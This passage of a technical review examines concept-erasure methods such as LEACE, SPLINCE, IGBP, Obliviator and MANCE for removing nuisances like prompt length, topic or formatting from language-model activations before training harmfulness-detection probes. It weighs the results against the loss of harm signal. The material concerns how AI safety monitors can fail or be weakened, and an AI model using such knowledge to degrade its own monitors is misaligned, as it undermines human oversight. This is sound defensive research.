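Random directions overlap much more in a four-dimensional network than in a language model. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. If the harm and length directions overlapped only by chance, erasing length would therefore barely affect a harmfulness probe. Substantial overlap would have to come from something the model learned. A developer can check for it by estimating the two directions with equal weight on all four label combinations (harmful or harmless, long or short), then computing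 the cosine between them.

### Topics that are themselves evidence of harm

Some properties predict harm because they are part of what makes a request harmful. A request for bomb-building instructions is harmful partly because of its topic. Replacing "bomb" with "bread", as in *False Sense of Security*, makes the request harmless, but making it longer does not.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe this difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without the label would produce the label. Both are low for a director's name in a film review, since replacing "Spielberg" does not make a positive review negative. When the task is to judge whether one sentence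 contradicts another, the word "not" often has high necessity, because removing it can remove the contradiction. But its sufficiency is low, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

By these definitions, length is usually like the director's name, and the topic of explosives is like the word "not". Changing the topic of a dangerous request can make it safe, but not every request about explosives is dangerous. For example, a history question about them is safe.

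A small example shows how treating such a topic as a nuisance can make a probe rank prompts less accurately. Let $t$ be +1 if a prompt is about explosives and −1 otherwise, and let $r$ be +1 if it asks for instructions and −1 otherwise. A prompt is harmful only if both are +1, and all four combinations are equally common. If the activation is $(t, r)$, the score $t + r$ ranks every harmful prompt above every benign one. Erasing the topic leaves only $r$, so a request for instructions for making explosives scores the same as one for baking bread, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.83. The two directions are perpendicular and $t$ and $r$ are independent, so the loss comes entirely from defining harm by both topic and request.

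Balancing the data cannot fix this example, because it contains no harmful prompts on other topics. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction between irrelevant and necessary features. An irrelevant feature predicts the label only because of how the data was collected, so balancing can make the two independent, as they should be. A necessary feature affects the label even in perfectly collected data, and removing such features from a model's representation significantly reduced performance in their experiments on contradiction and related judgements.

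Both kinds of association can occur together. People who write contradictions for a dataset tend to add "not", so the word appears in them more often than its meaning would explain. Similarly, chemistry may be over-represented in harmful prompts if testers favour it, but some chemistry requests are also harmful because of their subject. The cross-covariance combines these associations, so an eraser fitted to "chemistry" removes both.

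How to test for over-reliance also depends on the kind of feature. For length, a developer can change the feature and check that the score stays the same. Changing the topic from explosives to something else ought to change the score, so the developer instead has to keep the topic fixed and check whether the probe separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. The result then depends on what else differs between those requests. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Both of their test sets pair sentences that share most of their words, but the second does not follow from the first. The model was right on 93.6% of examples in one set and 56.2% in the other, which contained grammatical constructions that were rare in its training data.

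## Erasers that try to keep the harm signal

LEACE and Mean Projection use only the nuisance labels, so they delete evidence of harm when harm and the nuisance are associated. A developer training a harmfulness probe also has harm labels, and several newer methods use them to limit this loss. Some of these methods still make the nuisance linearly unpredictable across the whole dataset, while others remove only the variation associated with the nuisance among equally harmful prompts.

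### Keeping the covariance with harm

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters designed SPLINCE, which they called SPLICE in the first version of their paper. Let $c_z$ be the cross-covariance of the activations with the nuisance and $c_y$ their cross-covariance with harm. SPLINCE looks for a matrix $P$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$P c_z = 0, \qquad P c_y = c_y$$

The first condition is linear guardedness. The second keeps the difference between the average harmful activation and the average benign one exactly as it was. Of all the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least on average. Its solution is

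$$P = \Sigma^{1/2}\, V (U^\top V)^{-1} U^\top\, \Sigma^{-1/2}$$

The columns of $U$ form an orthonormal basis for the subspace perpendicular to the whitened $c_z$. The columns of $V$ span the whitened $c_y$ and every direction perpendicular to both whitened vectors. SPLINCE whitens the activation, moves it parallel to the whitened $c_z$ until it reaches the subspace spanned by $V$, and undoes the whitening. LEACE uses the same formula with $U$ in place of $V$, so the two erasers are identical when the whitened $c_z$ and $c_y$ are perpendicular.

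SPLINCE has no solution when $c_z$ and $c_y$ are parallel, as in the invented dataset where every list was harmful. When the two vectors are nearly parallel, a solution exists but magnifies noise. In the running example with 90% of long prompts and 10% of short ones harmful, $c_z = (0.8, 2)$ and $c_y = (1, 1.6)$, only about 10° apart. SPLINCE turns the activation into

$$\frac{x_1 - 0.4x_2}{0.36}\,(1,\; 1.6)$$

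This eraser preserves the original covariance with harm, $(1, 1.6)$, whereas LEACE reduces it to $(0.32, -0.09)$. But a probe can read only $x_1 - 0.4x_2$ after either eraser, and a retrained probe has an AUROC of 0.66 on training-like data in both cases. The same holds in any number of dimensions if the probe has no regularization, because the deleted direction alone determines which linear scores a probe can compute.

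### Where SPLINCE can make a difference

A frozen probe keeps the weights $w$ it learned before erasure. For any such weights, SPLINCE leaves the score's covariance with harm unchanged, because $w^\top P c_y = w^\top c_y$. The gap between the average harmful score and the average benign score therefore also stays the same. The table shows what happens to the ordinary probe from the running example, $x_1 + 0.66x_2$, when a developer applies an eraser to its inputs.

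| Eraser | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC, training-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| LEACE | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| SPLINCE | 4.1 | 6.7 | 0.66 |

SPLINCE restores the gap by stretching the remaining score, which stretches the noise equally, so with only two coordinates the ranking of prompts cannot change. In a real residual stream, a frozen probe's score also includes variation from many directions that neither eraser deletes. LEACE can shrink the harm component relative to that variation, and SPLINCE can then outperform LEACE.

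Regularization matters for a similar reason. When the penalty on the weights is strong, a logistic regression's weights stay near zero and point roughly along the covariance between its inputs and harm. SPLINCE preserves that covariance, so the probe can separate the classes with smaller weights. In the running example, the weights that produce $x_1 - 0.4x_2$ have squares summing to 0.04 after SPLINCE and 1.15 after LEACE. However, most pipelines standardize the erased activations before training, which removes this difference completely in the two-coordinate example and may remove part of it in larger representations.

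Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested regularized probes on short biographies used in earlier erasure research. The probes identified professors, and the eraser removed gender information. They varied the correlation between being a professor and gender across several versions of the training data, then tested on data with no correlation. In a second experiment, the probes detected toxic comments, and the eraser removed information about whether a comment was in English, German or French. After each projection, they retrained a logistic regression with a penalty tuned on validation data.

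They expected SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE and SAL to grow with the correlation, since the two cross-covariances then point in more similar directions. They report that SPLINCE outperformed the other erasers on the biographies. They used only three random seeds for the biographies and five for the comments. They also applied SPLINCE to language models without retraining the last layer, and report that it removed stereotypes while keeping correlated factual information.

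The advantage for retrained probes did not appear on the chest radiographs that He and colleagues used to study the downsides of erasure. When the researchers fitted the eraser on some patients and tested on others, SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.003 AUROC for retrained linear classifiers. Those classifiers had a penalty, so the equivalence theorem did not strictly apply. But the penalty had little influence, because its effect shrinks as the training set grows and each classifier had roughly 11,000 training images and only 768 coordinates. A harmfulness probe with 1,000 training prompts and 4,096 coordinates depends much more on its penalty, so SPLINCE might matter more there.

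### Disentangling before erasure

Another approach changes the activations before the eraser is fitted. Pont and Garth, in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, first measure how far two properties interfere with each other. Let $m$ be the amount by which the best linear probe for harm improves on a constant guess, and $m'$ the same amount after LEACE has erased length. The interference of length with harm is

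$$1 - \frac{m'}{m}$$

In the running example, a linear regression explains 67% of the variance in the harm label before erasure and 8.5% after, so the interference is 0.87. Interference is 0 when length and harm are unrelated.

The method then works as follows:

1. Average the interference in the two directions (erasing length to see the effect on harm, and the reverse) and multiply it by the smaller of the two properties' $m$ values.
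2. Build a landscape in which each property is a peak of height $m$, and the pass between two peaks is as high as their interaction from step 1.
3. Summarize the landscape by listing each peak's height and the height at which it joins a taller one.
4. Choose a target summary with lower passes, and use gradient descent to train a transformation of the activations whose summary comes close to that target.
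5. Fit an ordinary eraser on the transformed activations.

Pont and Garth report that this preparation raised worst-group accuracy on test data by an average of 21.89 points, while leaving about as much information about the unwanted property as before. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of task label and nuisance it handles worst, such as short harmful prompts. The average covers several datasets and erasers, so it does not give the gain for LEACE alone.

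Transforming the activations first cannot avoid the conflict between guardedness and harm detection, because the same conflict applies to the transformed activations. An invertible linear transformation would not even reduce the interference, since a linear probe can compute the same functions before and after it. A transformation that reduces the interference must therefore be nonlinear or discard information.

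Such a transformation could push harmful and benign prompts further apart. By the earlier formula for predicting the loss, with an association of 0.8, raising the separation $\Delta$ from 1.67 to 5 would raise the AUROC for long harmful prompts against short benign ones from 0.59 to 0.76. But a transformation trained on harm labels could learn shortcuts that the developer has not labelled, so it needs the same tests on unseen sources as the probe.

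### Estimating both directions at once

An earlier method gives up guardedness to protect the task. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, start from the observation that a classifier for the nuisance will use task features whenever the two are correlated. Their remedy is to train a nuisance classifier and a task classifier together and force their weight vectors to be perpendicular. For a harmfulness probe, this means solving

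$$\min_{w_y,\,w_z,\,b_y,\,b_z} \sum_i \left[\ell(y_i,\; w_y^\top x_i + b_y) + \ell(z_i,\; w_z^\top x_i + b_z)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_y^\top w_z = 0$$

Harm and length may each occupy several directions, so the full algorithm repeats this fit in two nested loops. The inner loop deletes the harm direction it just found and fits again, until a statistical test detects no further harm direction. The nuisance direction from the last fit is then perpendicular to every harm direction found. The outer loop deletes that nuisance direction from the original activations and reruns the inner loop, until a second test detects no further nuisance direction. The final eraser removes only the nuisance directions.

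Holstege and colleagues tested joint estimation on three standard benchmarks for spurious correlation: Waterbirds (where the type of bird correlates with the background), the CelebA photographs, and MultiNLI. They reported that it identified the two sets of directions better than existing erasers and removed only the nuisance. Those comparisons predate SPLINCE, and the SPLINCE paper by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters lists joint estimation among the methods that give up linear guardedness to retain task information.

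The method assumes that harm and the nuisance occupy perpendicular subspaces. If the model represents them along overlapping directions, at least one of the two estimated subspaces must be wrong. Holstege and colleagues answer that high-dimensional subspaces leave enough room for perpendicular parts that still predict each label well. That may be true, but removing only the perpendicular part of the nuisance leaves some of it in place.

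Even perpendicular directions do not guarantee the right answer. In the running example, harm lies along $x_1$ and length along $x_2$. Suppose that the two classifiers start on these true axes, and that we rotate both by a small angle, turning the harm direction towards length. The harm classifier improves, because length helps to predict harm in these data. The length classifier gets worse, because its direction turns away from harm. With an association of 0.8, the slope of the total loss at the true axes is

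$$6.4\,(v_z - v_y)$$

where $v_y$ and $v_z$ are the averages of $p(1-p)$ for the two classifiers, a measure of how uncertain their predictions are. The slope is zero only if harm and length are equally easy to read. Length is easier here, so the fit turns the harm direction towards it. The deleted direction turns too, and the retrained probe keeps part of the length shortcut.

### Erasing within each harm label

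Task-conditional LEACE, the variant that He and colleagues propose, changes what the eraser has to remove. Long and short prompts must have the same average activation among harmful prompts, and again among benign ones, but not in the dataset as a whole. With $c_1$ and $c_0$ again standing for the cross-covariances with length among harmful and benign prompts, the eraser is

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P_C\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

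where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ come from all the prompts together, and $P_C$ is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by $\Sigma^{-1/2}c_1$ and $\Sigma^{-1/2}c_0$. For a binary nuisance, it deletes at most two directions.

Existing LEACE code can fit this eraser, because it is ordinary LEACE with two numeric nuisance columns. Length is coded as 1 or 0. For harmful prompts, the first column holds the prompt's length minus the average length of harmful prompts, and for benign prompts it holds 0. The second column holds the same difference for benign prompts, using their own average, and 0 for harmful ones. LEACE's optimality guarantee still applies, so no other eraser of the form $Px + b$ meets the within-label condition with a smaller average squared change to the activations.

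A linear probe trained after this erasure must satisfy $w^\top c_1 = 0$ and $w^\top c_0 = 0$. It therefore gives long and short prompts with the same harm label the same average score, but long prompts may still score higher overall if more of them are harmful. In the running example, $c_1$ and $c_0$ both point along $x_2$, and the eraser turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1, 0.8x_1)$. The retrained probe uses only $x_1$ and has an AUROC of 0.92 on training-like, decorrelated and reversed data.

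Length remains linearly predictable from these activations, but only through harm. He and colleagues show that on the fitting data

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(x), z) = (\ell_1 - \ell_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(r(x), y)$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the shares of harmful and benign prompts that are long, and $y$ and $z$ are coded as 1 or 0. This is the covariance one would expect if the activations revealed nothing about length beyond what the harm label already implies.

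The developer needs harm labels only to fit the eraser, and then applies the same eraser to every prompt at deployment. An earlier method, which He and colleagues cite, fits a separate LEACE eraser for each task class and uses a predicted label to choose between them. This would be circular for a harmfulness probe, because the system would have to classify a prompt as harmful or benign before preparing the activations for that classification.

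### Results on radiographs and faces

On the chest radiographs, where the task is to detect pneumothorax and the nuisance is a chest tube, the within-label eraser recovered most of the performance lost with LEACE. The table gives AUROCs for linear classifiers on RAD-DINO embeddings.

| Measurement | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
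| Pneumothorax with a tube, against neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax without a tube, against neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube, predicted from the pneumothorax score | 0.909 | 0.569 | 0.835 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The total loss fell by 76%, from 0.176 to 0.042, and by about three quarters with two other image models. Some of the recovery could come from letting the classifier use tubes again, but not all of it, because AUROC also rose from 0.808 to 0.854 among images without tubes. The pneumothorax score also predicted tubes less well than the true diagnosis does (0.835 against 0.886), whereas without erasure it predicted them better.

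The within-label guarantee held only approximately for new patients, as the last row of the table shows. A linear classifier could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, slightly better than after LEACE. The difference came from patients without pneumothorax, where the AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.608 after LEACE. The fitting data contained only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions accurately. In a later analysis, He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same embeddings they then tested for tube information. The AUROCs within the two diagnosis groups fell to 0.502 and 0.483, so the earlier excess came mostly from the shortage of examples.

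On the celebrity photographs, the benefit depended on how strongly the two attributes were correlated. The outcome measured was the loss in AUROC from pairs of images that differ in the erased attribute.

| Association between attributes | Average association | Change in loss relative to LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 0.013 | +0.0003 to +0.0009 |
| Middle third | 0.063 | Close to 0 |
| Strongest third | 0.226 | −0.020 to −0.022 |

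In the third of attribute pairs with the strongest association, the within-label eraser removed about two thirds of the loss. In the weakest third it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one and there is almost no association to protect. The test that He and colleagues had planned, of the average gain across all 85 pairs, failed. The $p$-values for the four image models ranged from 0.014 to 0.039 before correction for running twelve tests, and from 0.056 to 0.109 after it. The evidence for a gain rests on strongly associated attributes, and mostly on one medical dataset. He and colleagues did not test the method on language-model activations.

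The method also cannot separate overlapping directions. If the model represents harm and length along similar directions even among equally harmful prompts, $c_1$ and $c_0$ contain part of the harm direction, and deleting them removes as much of the harm signal as ordinary LEACE would on balanced data.

### Fitting on benign or balanced prompts

A developer can come close to the within-label eraser with ordinary LEACE or Mean Projection by choosing different fitting prompts. This is a deduction from the formula that splits the cross-covariance, not an experimental result. The part that runs through the harm label is proportional to $q(1-q)(\ell_1 - \ell_0)$, where $q$ is the share of harmful prompts. If all the fitting prompts are benign, $q = 0$, so this part is zero and only $c_0$ remains. If the same share of harmful and benign prompts is long, $\ell_1 - \ell_0 = 0$, so this part is also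 zero and a weighted average of $c_1$ and $c_0$ remains.

| Fitting method | Deletes | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE on benign prompts | $c_0$ | Benign, long and short |
| LEACE on balanced prompts | An average of $c_1$ and $c_0$ | All four combinations |
| Task-conditional LEACE | $c_1$ and $c_0$ | All four combinations |

If length changes the activations in the same direction in harmful and benign prompts, then $c_1$ and $c_0$ are parallel and all three methods delete the same direction. Retraining an unregularized probe then gives the same result with all three. If the directions differ, only task-conditional LEACE removes both. Fitting only on benign prompts would miss, for example, a direction that appears only when a long prompt makes the model refuse.

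The first option is attractive because benign prompts are much easier to collect than harmful ones. It can even help when the topic is part of the harm. In the earlier example, where only requests for instructions ($r$) about explosives ($t$) are harmful, ordinary erasure of the topic lowered the AUROC from 1 to 0.83. Among benign prompts alone, the covariance of $(t, r)$ with the topic is proportional to $(2, -1)$, because a benign prompt about explosives never asks for instructions. A probe that gives this direction no weight can use the score $t + 2r$, which is 3 for every harmful prompt and at most 2 for every benign one, so the AUROC stays at 1.

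However, an eraser fitted only on benign prompts can still delete some of the harm signal, because benign prompts differ in how close they come to being harmful. A question about how poisons work is closer than a request for a recipe, though both are labeled benign. If benign chemistry prompts are borderline more often than other benign prompts, the average difference between the two groups will include some of that closeness to harm, and the eraser will delete it. Checking how often the prompts in each topic are borderline before fitting would show how serious this problem is.

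To balance the data without discarding prompts, a developer can weight each prompt by $P(y)P(z)/P(y,z)$, the frequency its combination of labels would have if the labels were independent, divided by the combination's actual frequency. In the running example, a long harmful prompt gets a weight of 0.56 and a long benign one a weight of 5. These unequal weights make the estimates noisier. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted prompts give estimates about as precise as 360 equally weighted ones would. Discarding prompts until the four combinations were equally common would leave only 200.

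### The prompts these methods require

Both task-conditional LEACE and balanced fitting need harmful and benign prompts in every nuisance group. Precision depends on the rarest combination of label and nuisance group, so even a large dataset can be inadequate. He and colleagues' rough formula for the error of an ordinary eraser also applies within each label. For 768 coordinates and a rarest group of 100 examples, as in the radiographs, it gives an upper reference AUROC of 0.98 for a classifier that detects the remaining nuisance. The classifier they trained reached only 0.651, but the formula still shows that 100 examples determine a direction poorly.

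The number of groups grows quickly when a developer erases several nuisances. The earlier combined eraser for length, topic and formatting deleted up to 17 directions. A within-label version could delete 34 and would need enough harmful and benign prompts for each length bin, topic and formatting flag.

A developer can often write the missing prompts for length and formatting. Adding a numbered list to a harmless request or removing one from a harmful request usually leaves the harm label unchanged. Writing the missing prompts for topic is harder, since changing the topic can change whether the request is harmful, and some topics may have no realistic harmful examples.

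When the nuisance is a prompt's source and each dataset is entirely harmful or entirely benign, the source determines the harm label. Ordinary LEACE with one column per source would therefore remove all linear evidence of harm. A within-label eraser could still equalise the average activations of the harmful datasets, and separately those of the benign datasets. With nine datasets of each kind, this would delete at most 16 directions. It would remove the style that distinguishes AdvBench from HarmBench, but would leave any style that all nine harmful datasets share and no benign dataset has, because the labels provide no way to distinguish that style from harm.

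## What nonlinear probes can still read after linear erasure

Linear erasure stops a linear predictor by making the group averages equal, but it usually leaves differences in spread and in how coordinates combine, which a nonlinear probe can use.

### Equal means, different spread

Suppose one coordinate $x$ of the activation is normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for plain-text prompts and 3 for prompts that contain a list. Because the two means are equal, the cross-covariance with "list" is zero, and LEACE and Mean Projection leave the coordinate unchanged. But values far from 0 mostly come from prompts with lists. If the groups are equally common, guessing "list" whenever $|x|$ exceeds 1.57 is right for 74% of prompts, and ranking prompts by $|x|$ gives an AUROC of 0.80.

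A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network with at least one hidden layer, needs only two hidden units to compute this:

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

An attention probe, which averages over tokens with weights that depend on the activations, can do something similar. Suppose $x$ varies from token to token with the same two spreads. If the probe weights each token by $e^{x/3}$ and averages $x$, high values count for more, so a wider spread gives a higher average. With enough tokens, this average approaches a third of the variance, which is 0.33 for plain text and 3 for lists.

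Much smaller differences in spread can matter because they add up across coordinates. If lists raise each coordinate's standard deviation by 20%, the AUROC is 0.56 from one coordinate but about 0.97 from 100 independent coordinates.

If 90% of the list prompts and 10% of the plain ones are harmful, a probe that uses $|x|$ as its harm score has an AUROC of 0.74, which falls to 0.26 if the association reverses. A linear probe on $x$ would score 0.5 in both cases. Even complete linear erasure can therefore leave a nonlinear probe with a shortcut that fails on other data.

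### What linear erasure does to a nonlinear monitor

The proof that linear guardedness reduces harm detection applies only to linear scores, so a nonlinear monitor may lose very little. When He and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about chest tubes in the chest radiograph experiment, an MLP's AUROC for pneumothorax fell by 0.021, from 0.918 to 0.897, while the linear classifier's fell by 0.176. With task-conditional LEACE, the MLP's AUROC fell by slightly less, 0.015.

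Nonlinear probes can often still read the nuisance too. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023, *Shielded Representations*) used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. Accuracy at predicting profession barely changed, from 79.9% to 79.8%, but an MLP could still predict gender with 98.6% accuracy, down from 99.3% before erasure. In the earlier experiments on BERT biographies, R-LACE had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance.

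A probe does not necessarily use everything it can read. Iskander and colleagues also compared how often the profession classifier recognised each profession for men and for women. The typical gap fell from 15.6 to 13.5 percentage points after R-LACE, so linear erasure may weaken a shortcut without reliably removing it.

Some linear corrections make the nuisance easier for a nonlinear probe to read. He and colleagues tested post-hoc orthogonalization, which needs every item's true nuisance label. Among images with the same task label, it raised an MLP's AUROC for detecting the nuisance by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unmodified embeddings.

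### Kernel erasure

Kernel erasure first computes nonlinear features of the activation, then applies a linear eraser to those features. For the list example, the features could be $(x, x^2)$. Their averages are $(0, 1)$ for plain text and $(0, 9)$ for lists, so the eraser deletes the second feature.

But the first feature is still there, and a nonlinear probe can square it again. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, make this objection to kernel versions of R-LACE and SAL. Those methods protect against predictors that are linear in the chosen feature space, but nonlinear ones can still succeed. Akbari and colleagues are promoting a rival method, but according to Iskander and colleagues, the inventors of kernelized R-LACE also found that its protection failed against other classifiers, even ones using the same kernel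 with different parameters.

### Moving activations to a decision boundary

Iskander and colleagues' own method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), extends INLP to neural networks. It trains a network $f$ to predict the nuisance, where $f(x)$ is positive for one group and negative for the other, then moves each activation towards the boundary where the network is undecided:

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

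The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ gives the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. The method moves each activation along this direction, trains a new network on the moved activations, and repeats. If $f$ is linear, each round is an ordinary INLP projection.

In the list example, a network that computes $|x| - 1.57$ would move every positive value to 1.57 and every negative value to −1.57. This would remove the difference in spread and anything else that the size of $x$ encoded.

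The table shows how often classifiers recovered gender from GloVe word vectors after erasure. The nonlinear classifier was a support vector machine with a kernel that allows curved boundaries.

| Eraser | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelized R-LACE | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

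On the BERT biographies, IGBP reduced nonlinear recovery of gender to 69.7%, profession accuracy to 78.8%, and the gap between men and women to 9.9 points. This clearly improves on linear erasure, but gender was still readable well above chance. IGBP also has to run its whole sequence of networks on every new input, which slows a deployed monitor.

### Obliviator

IGBP removes the information its latest network has detected. Akbari and colleagues minimise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of dependence. HSIC combines the squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of the activation and functions of the nuisance label. In the list example, HSIC is positive because $x^2$ covaries with the label, even though $x$ does not. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when the activation and the nuisance label are independent.

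Their method, Obliviator, alternates between two steps. It first trains a neural network to transform the activations so that their HSIC with the nuisance falls while their HSIC with the original activations, and with the task label if there is one, stays high. It then looks for functions of the transformed activations that covary with the information to keep but not with the nuisance, and passes those functions to the next round.

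Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies and on tweets, where they erased the author's dialect as a proxy for race. In the main comparisons, Obliviator brought nonlinear classifiers close to chance, while the best competing method left them 8 to 14 points above chance. Obliviator also preserved more task information when the activations came from more capable language models.

The trade-off worsened when the researchers strengthened the association between dialect and sentiment in the data. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence. Even a perfect estimate would not have prevented all of the loss, because when two labels are associated, removing all information about one limits how much information about the other can be preserved.

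### MANCE

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the idea that real activations occupy only a small, curved part of the available space. If an eraser moves activations outside that region, it may damage other information. MANCE therefore restricts each change to directions in which similar activations naturally vary:

1. Train an MLP to predict the nuisance, and compute the gradient of its prediction for each activation.
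2. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited activations, and identify the main directions in which those neighbours differ.
3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours differ more.
4. Remove the activation's component along the resulting direction, but limit the move to a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
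5. Repeat, training a new MLP every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. In the list example, this extra step would delete $x$.

Avitan and colleagues tested the methods on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, erasing sycophancy, gender or safety labels. The table shows an MLP's accuracy at recovering the label after erasure, minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common value. Each method could lower accuracy on a control task, such as predicting profession, by at most 10 points.

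| Eraser | Average excess accuracy | Cases within 0.5 points of chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE and covariance step | 8.9 points | 16 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.4 points | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 2.7 points | 17 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 points | 35 of 39 |

The covariance step alone removed about half of what LEACE left, so differences in spread like those in the list example seem to be common in real activations. A variant of MANCE++ without the restriction to natural directions left 6 to 10 points and often harmed performance on the control task too much.

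These figures probably overstate how well the iterative methods work, because Avitan and colleagues evaluated each round on the test set and then reported the round that erased the most within the permitted damage. MANCE also takes a lot of compute, since it needs a neighbour search and a matrix decomposition for every activation in every round. A monitor that ran it on every prompt would lose much of the compute saving that makes probes attractive.

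### The conditional encoder-decoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective with two neural networks:

1. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $z = e(x)$ of 512 numbers.
2. A decoder receives the code and the true nuisance label $c$, and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training lowers the reconstruction error and the dependence between the code and the label at the same time:
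$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - d(z, c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z, c)$$
4. After training, the developer discards the decoder and trains the probe on the codes. New prompts need no nuisance label.

Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code does not need to contain it. In the list example, suppose another coordinate reveals whether a prompt has a list. The encoder can then divide $x$ by 3 for lists, which gives both groups the same spread. The decoder can multiply by 3 to recover the original. Unlike IGBP's projection, this keeps the information in the size of $x$.

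Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the nuisance, the code retains as much information about the activation as any independent code can. The proof assumes that the activation combines the nuisance with independent content, and it doesn't show that training will reach this ideal.

On the BERT biographies, an MLP predicted gender from the codes with 55.6% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the majority gender. An MLP predicted profession from the codes with 73.3% accuracy, and a different classifier predicted it from the original vectors with 80.5% accuracy. With Obliviator, at a similar level of gender recovery, profession accuracy was about 56% when the method didn't use profession labels and 61% when it did.

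Some dependence between the codes and dialect remained in two experiments on tweets. A statistical test detected none in samples of 1,000 tweets, but with samples of 5,000 it detected dependence in 13 of 20 in one experiment and 10 of 20 in the other.

In a simulation, Simai and colleagues also made the nuisance increasingly dependent on one of three content variables. The nuisance stayed unreadable and the code kept the other two variables, but it gradually lost the one linked to the nuisance. Activations used to train a harmfulness probe could lose information about harm in the same way if harm is linked to length, topic or formatting.

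### Limits on any complete eraser

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on what can survive. Let $X$ be the activation, $A$ the nuisance and $Z$ the erased activation. The mutual information $I(Z;X)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $X$, and the conditional entropy $H(X \mid A)$ measures how much uncertainty about $X$ remains once $A$ is known. If $Z$ is independent of $A$, then

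$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X \mid A) \le H(X \mid A)$$

The equality holds because the eraser takes only $X$ as input, so $A$ adds no information about $Z$ once $X$ is known. The paper assumes that activations take finitely many values and that no value occurs in two nuisance groups. If the groups have the same probabilities attached to different values, an eraser can reach the bound by matching values of equal probability one to one across groups. Otherwise, complete erasure is still possible but may lose more information.

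The bound concerns information in general, but the same argument applies to the harm label $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y) \le H(Y \mid A)$$

If harm and the nuisance are independent, all the harm information can survive. If every list is harmful and every plain prompt is benign, none of it can. If lists and plain prompts are equally common, and 90% of lists and 10% of plain prompts are harmful, at most 0.47 of the harm label's 1 bit can survive.

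A score that is independent of formatting must flag the same share of lists as of plain prompts, although their harmful rates differ by 80 percentage points. On data with this association, its accuracy cannot exceed 60% and its AUROC cannot exceed 0.68, even if harm could be predicted perfectly from the original activations. In the earlier example with the same association, a linear probe already reached an AUROC of 0.66 after LEACE.

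The same calculation helps explain the MLP's small loss on the radiographs. The study's counts imply that about 39% of the pneumothorax images showed a tube. If the erased embeddings had been independent of tubes, no classifier could have exceeded an AUROC of about 0.85. The MLP reached 0.897, so the embeddings must still have contained information about tubes.

A developer could avoid this limit by requiring independence only among prompts with the same harm label, as task-conditional LEACE does for averages. For example, the developer could calculate the encoder-decoder's HSIC penalty separately for harmful and benign prompts. The papers on IGBP, Obliviator, MANCE and the encoder-decoder do not test this.

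### Tests related to harmfulness

None of these papers removes length, topic or formatting from activations and then trains a harmfulness probe. Two of them erase or alter the harm-related label, which the proposed use would preserve. Avitan and colleagues erased a safety label while trying to preserve information about helpfulness, and MANCE++ reduced an MLP's accuracy to chance on 11 of 13 models. Simai and colleagues used their decoder to change toxic activations into non-toxic ones in Qwen2.5-7B.

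Simai and colleagues' experiment also shows how closely topic and harm can be linked. They sorted prompts into 20 topics, and topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. If half the prompts belong to mostly toxic topics, a detector whose output is independent of topic could classify at most about 79% of all the prompts correctly.

The closest test is in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, which erased information about religion from OpenAI text embeddings of online comments and then trained a model to predict toxicity. The predictions depended less on religion, and error rose only slightly. The experiment did not test a chat model's residual stream or prompts that seek harmful answers.

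## How to check what was removed

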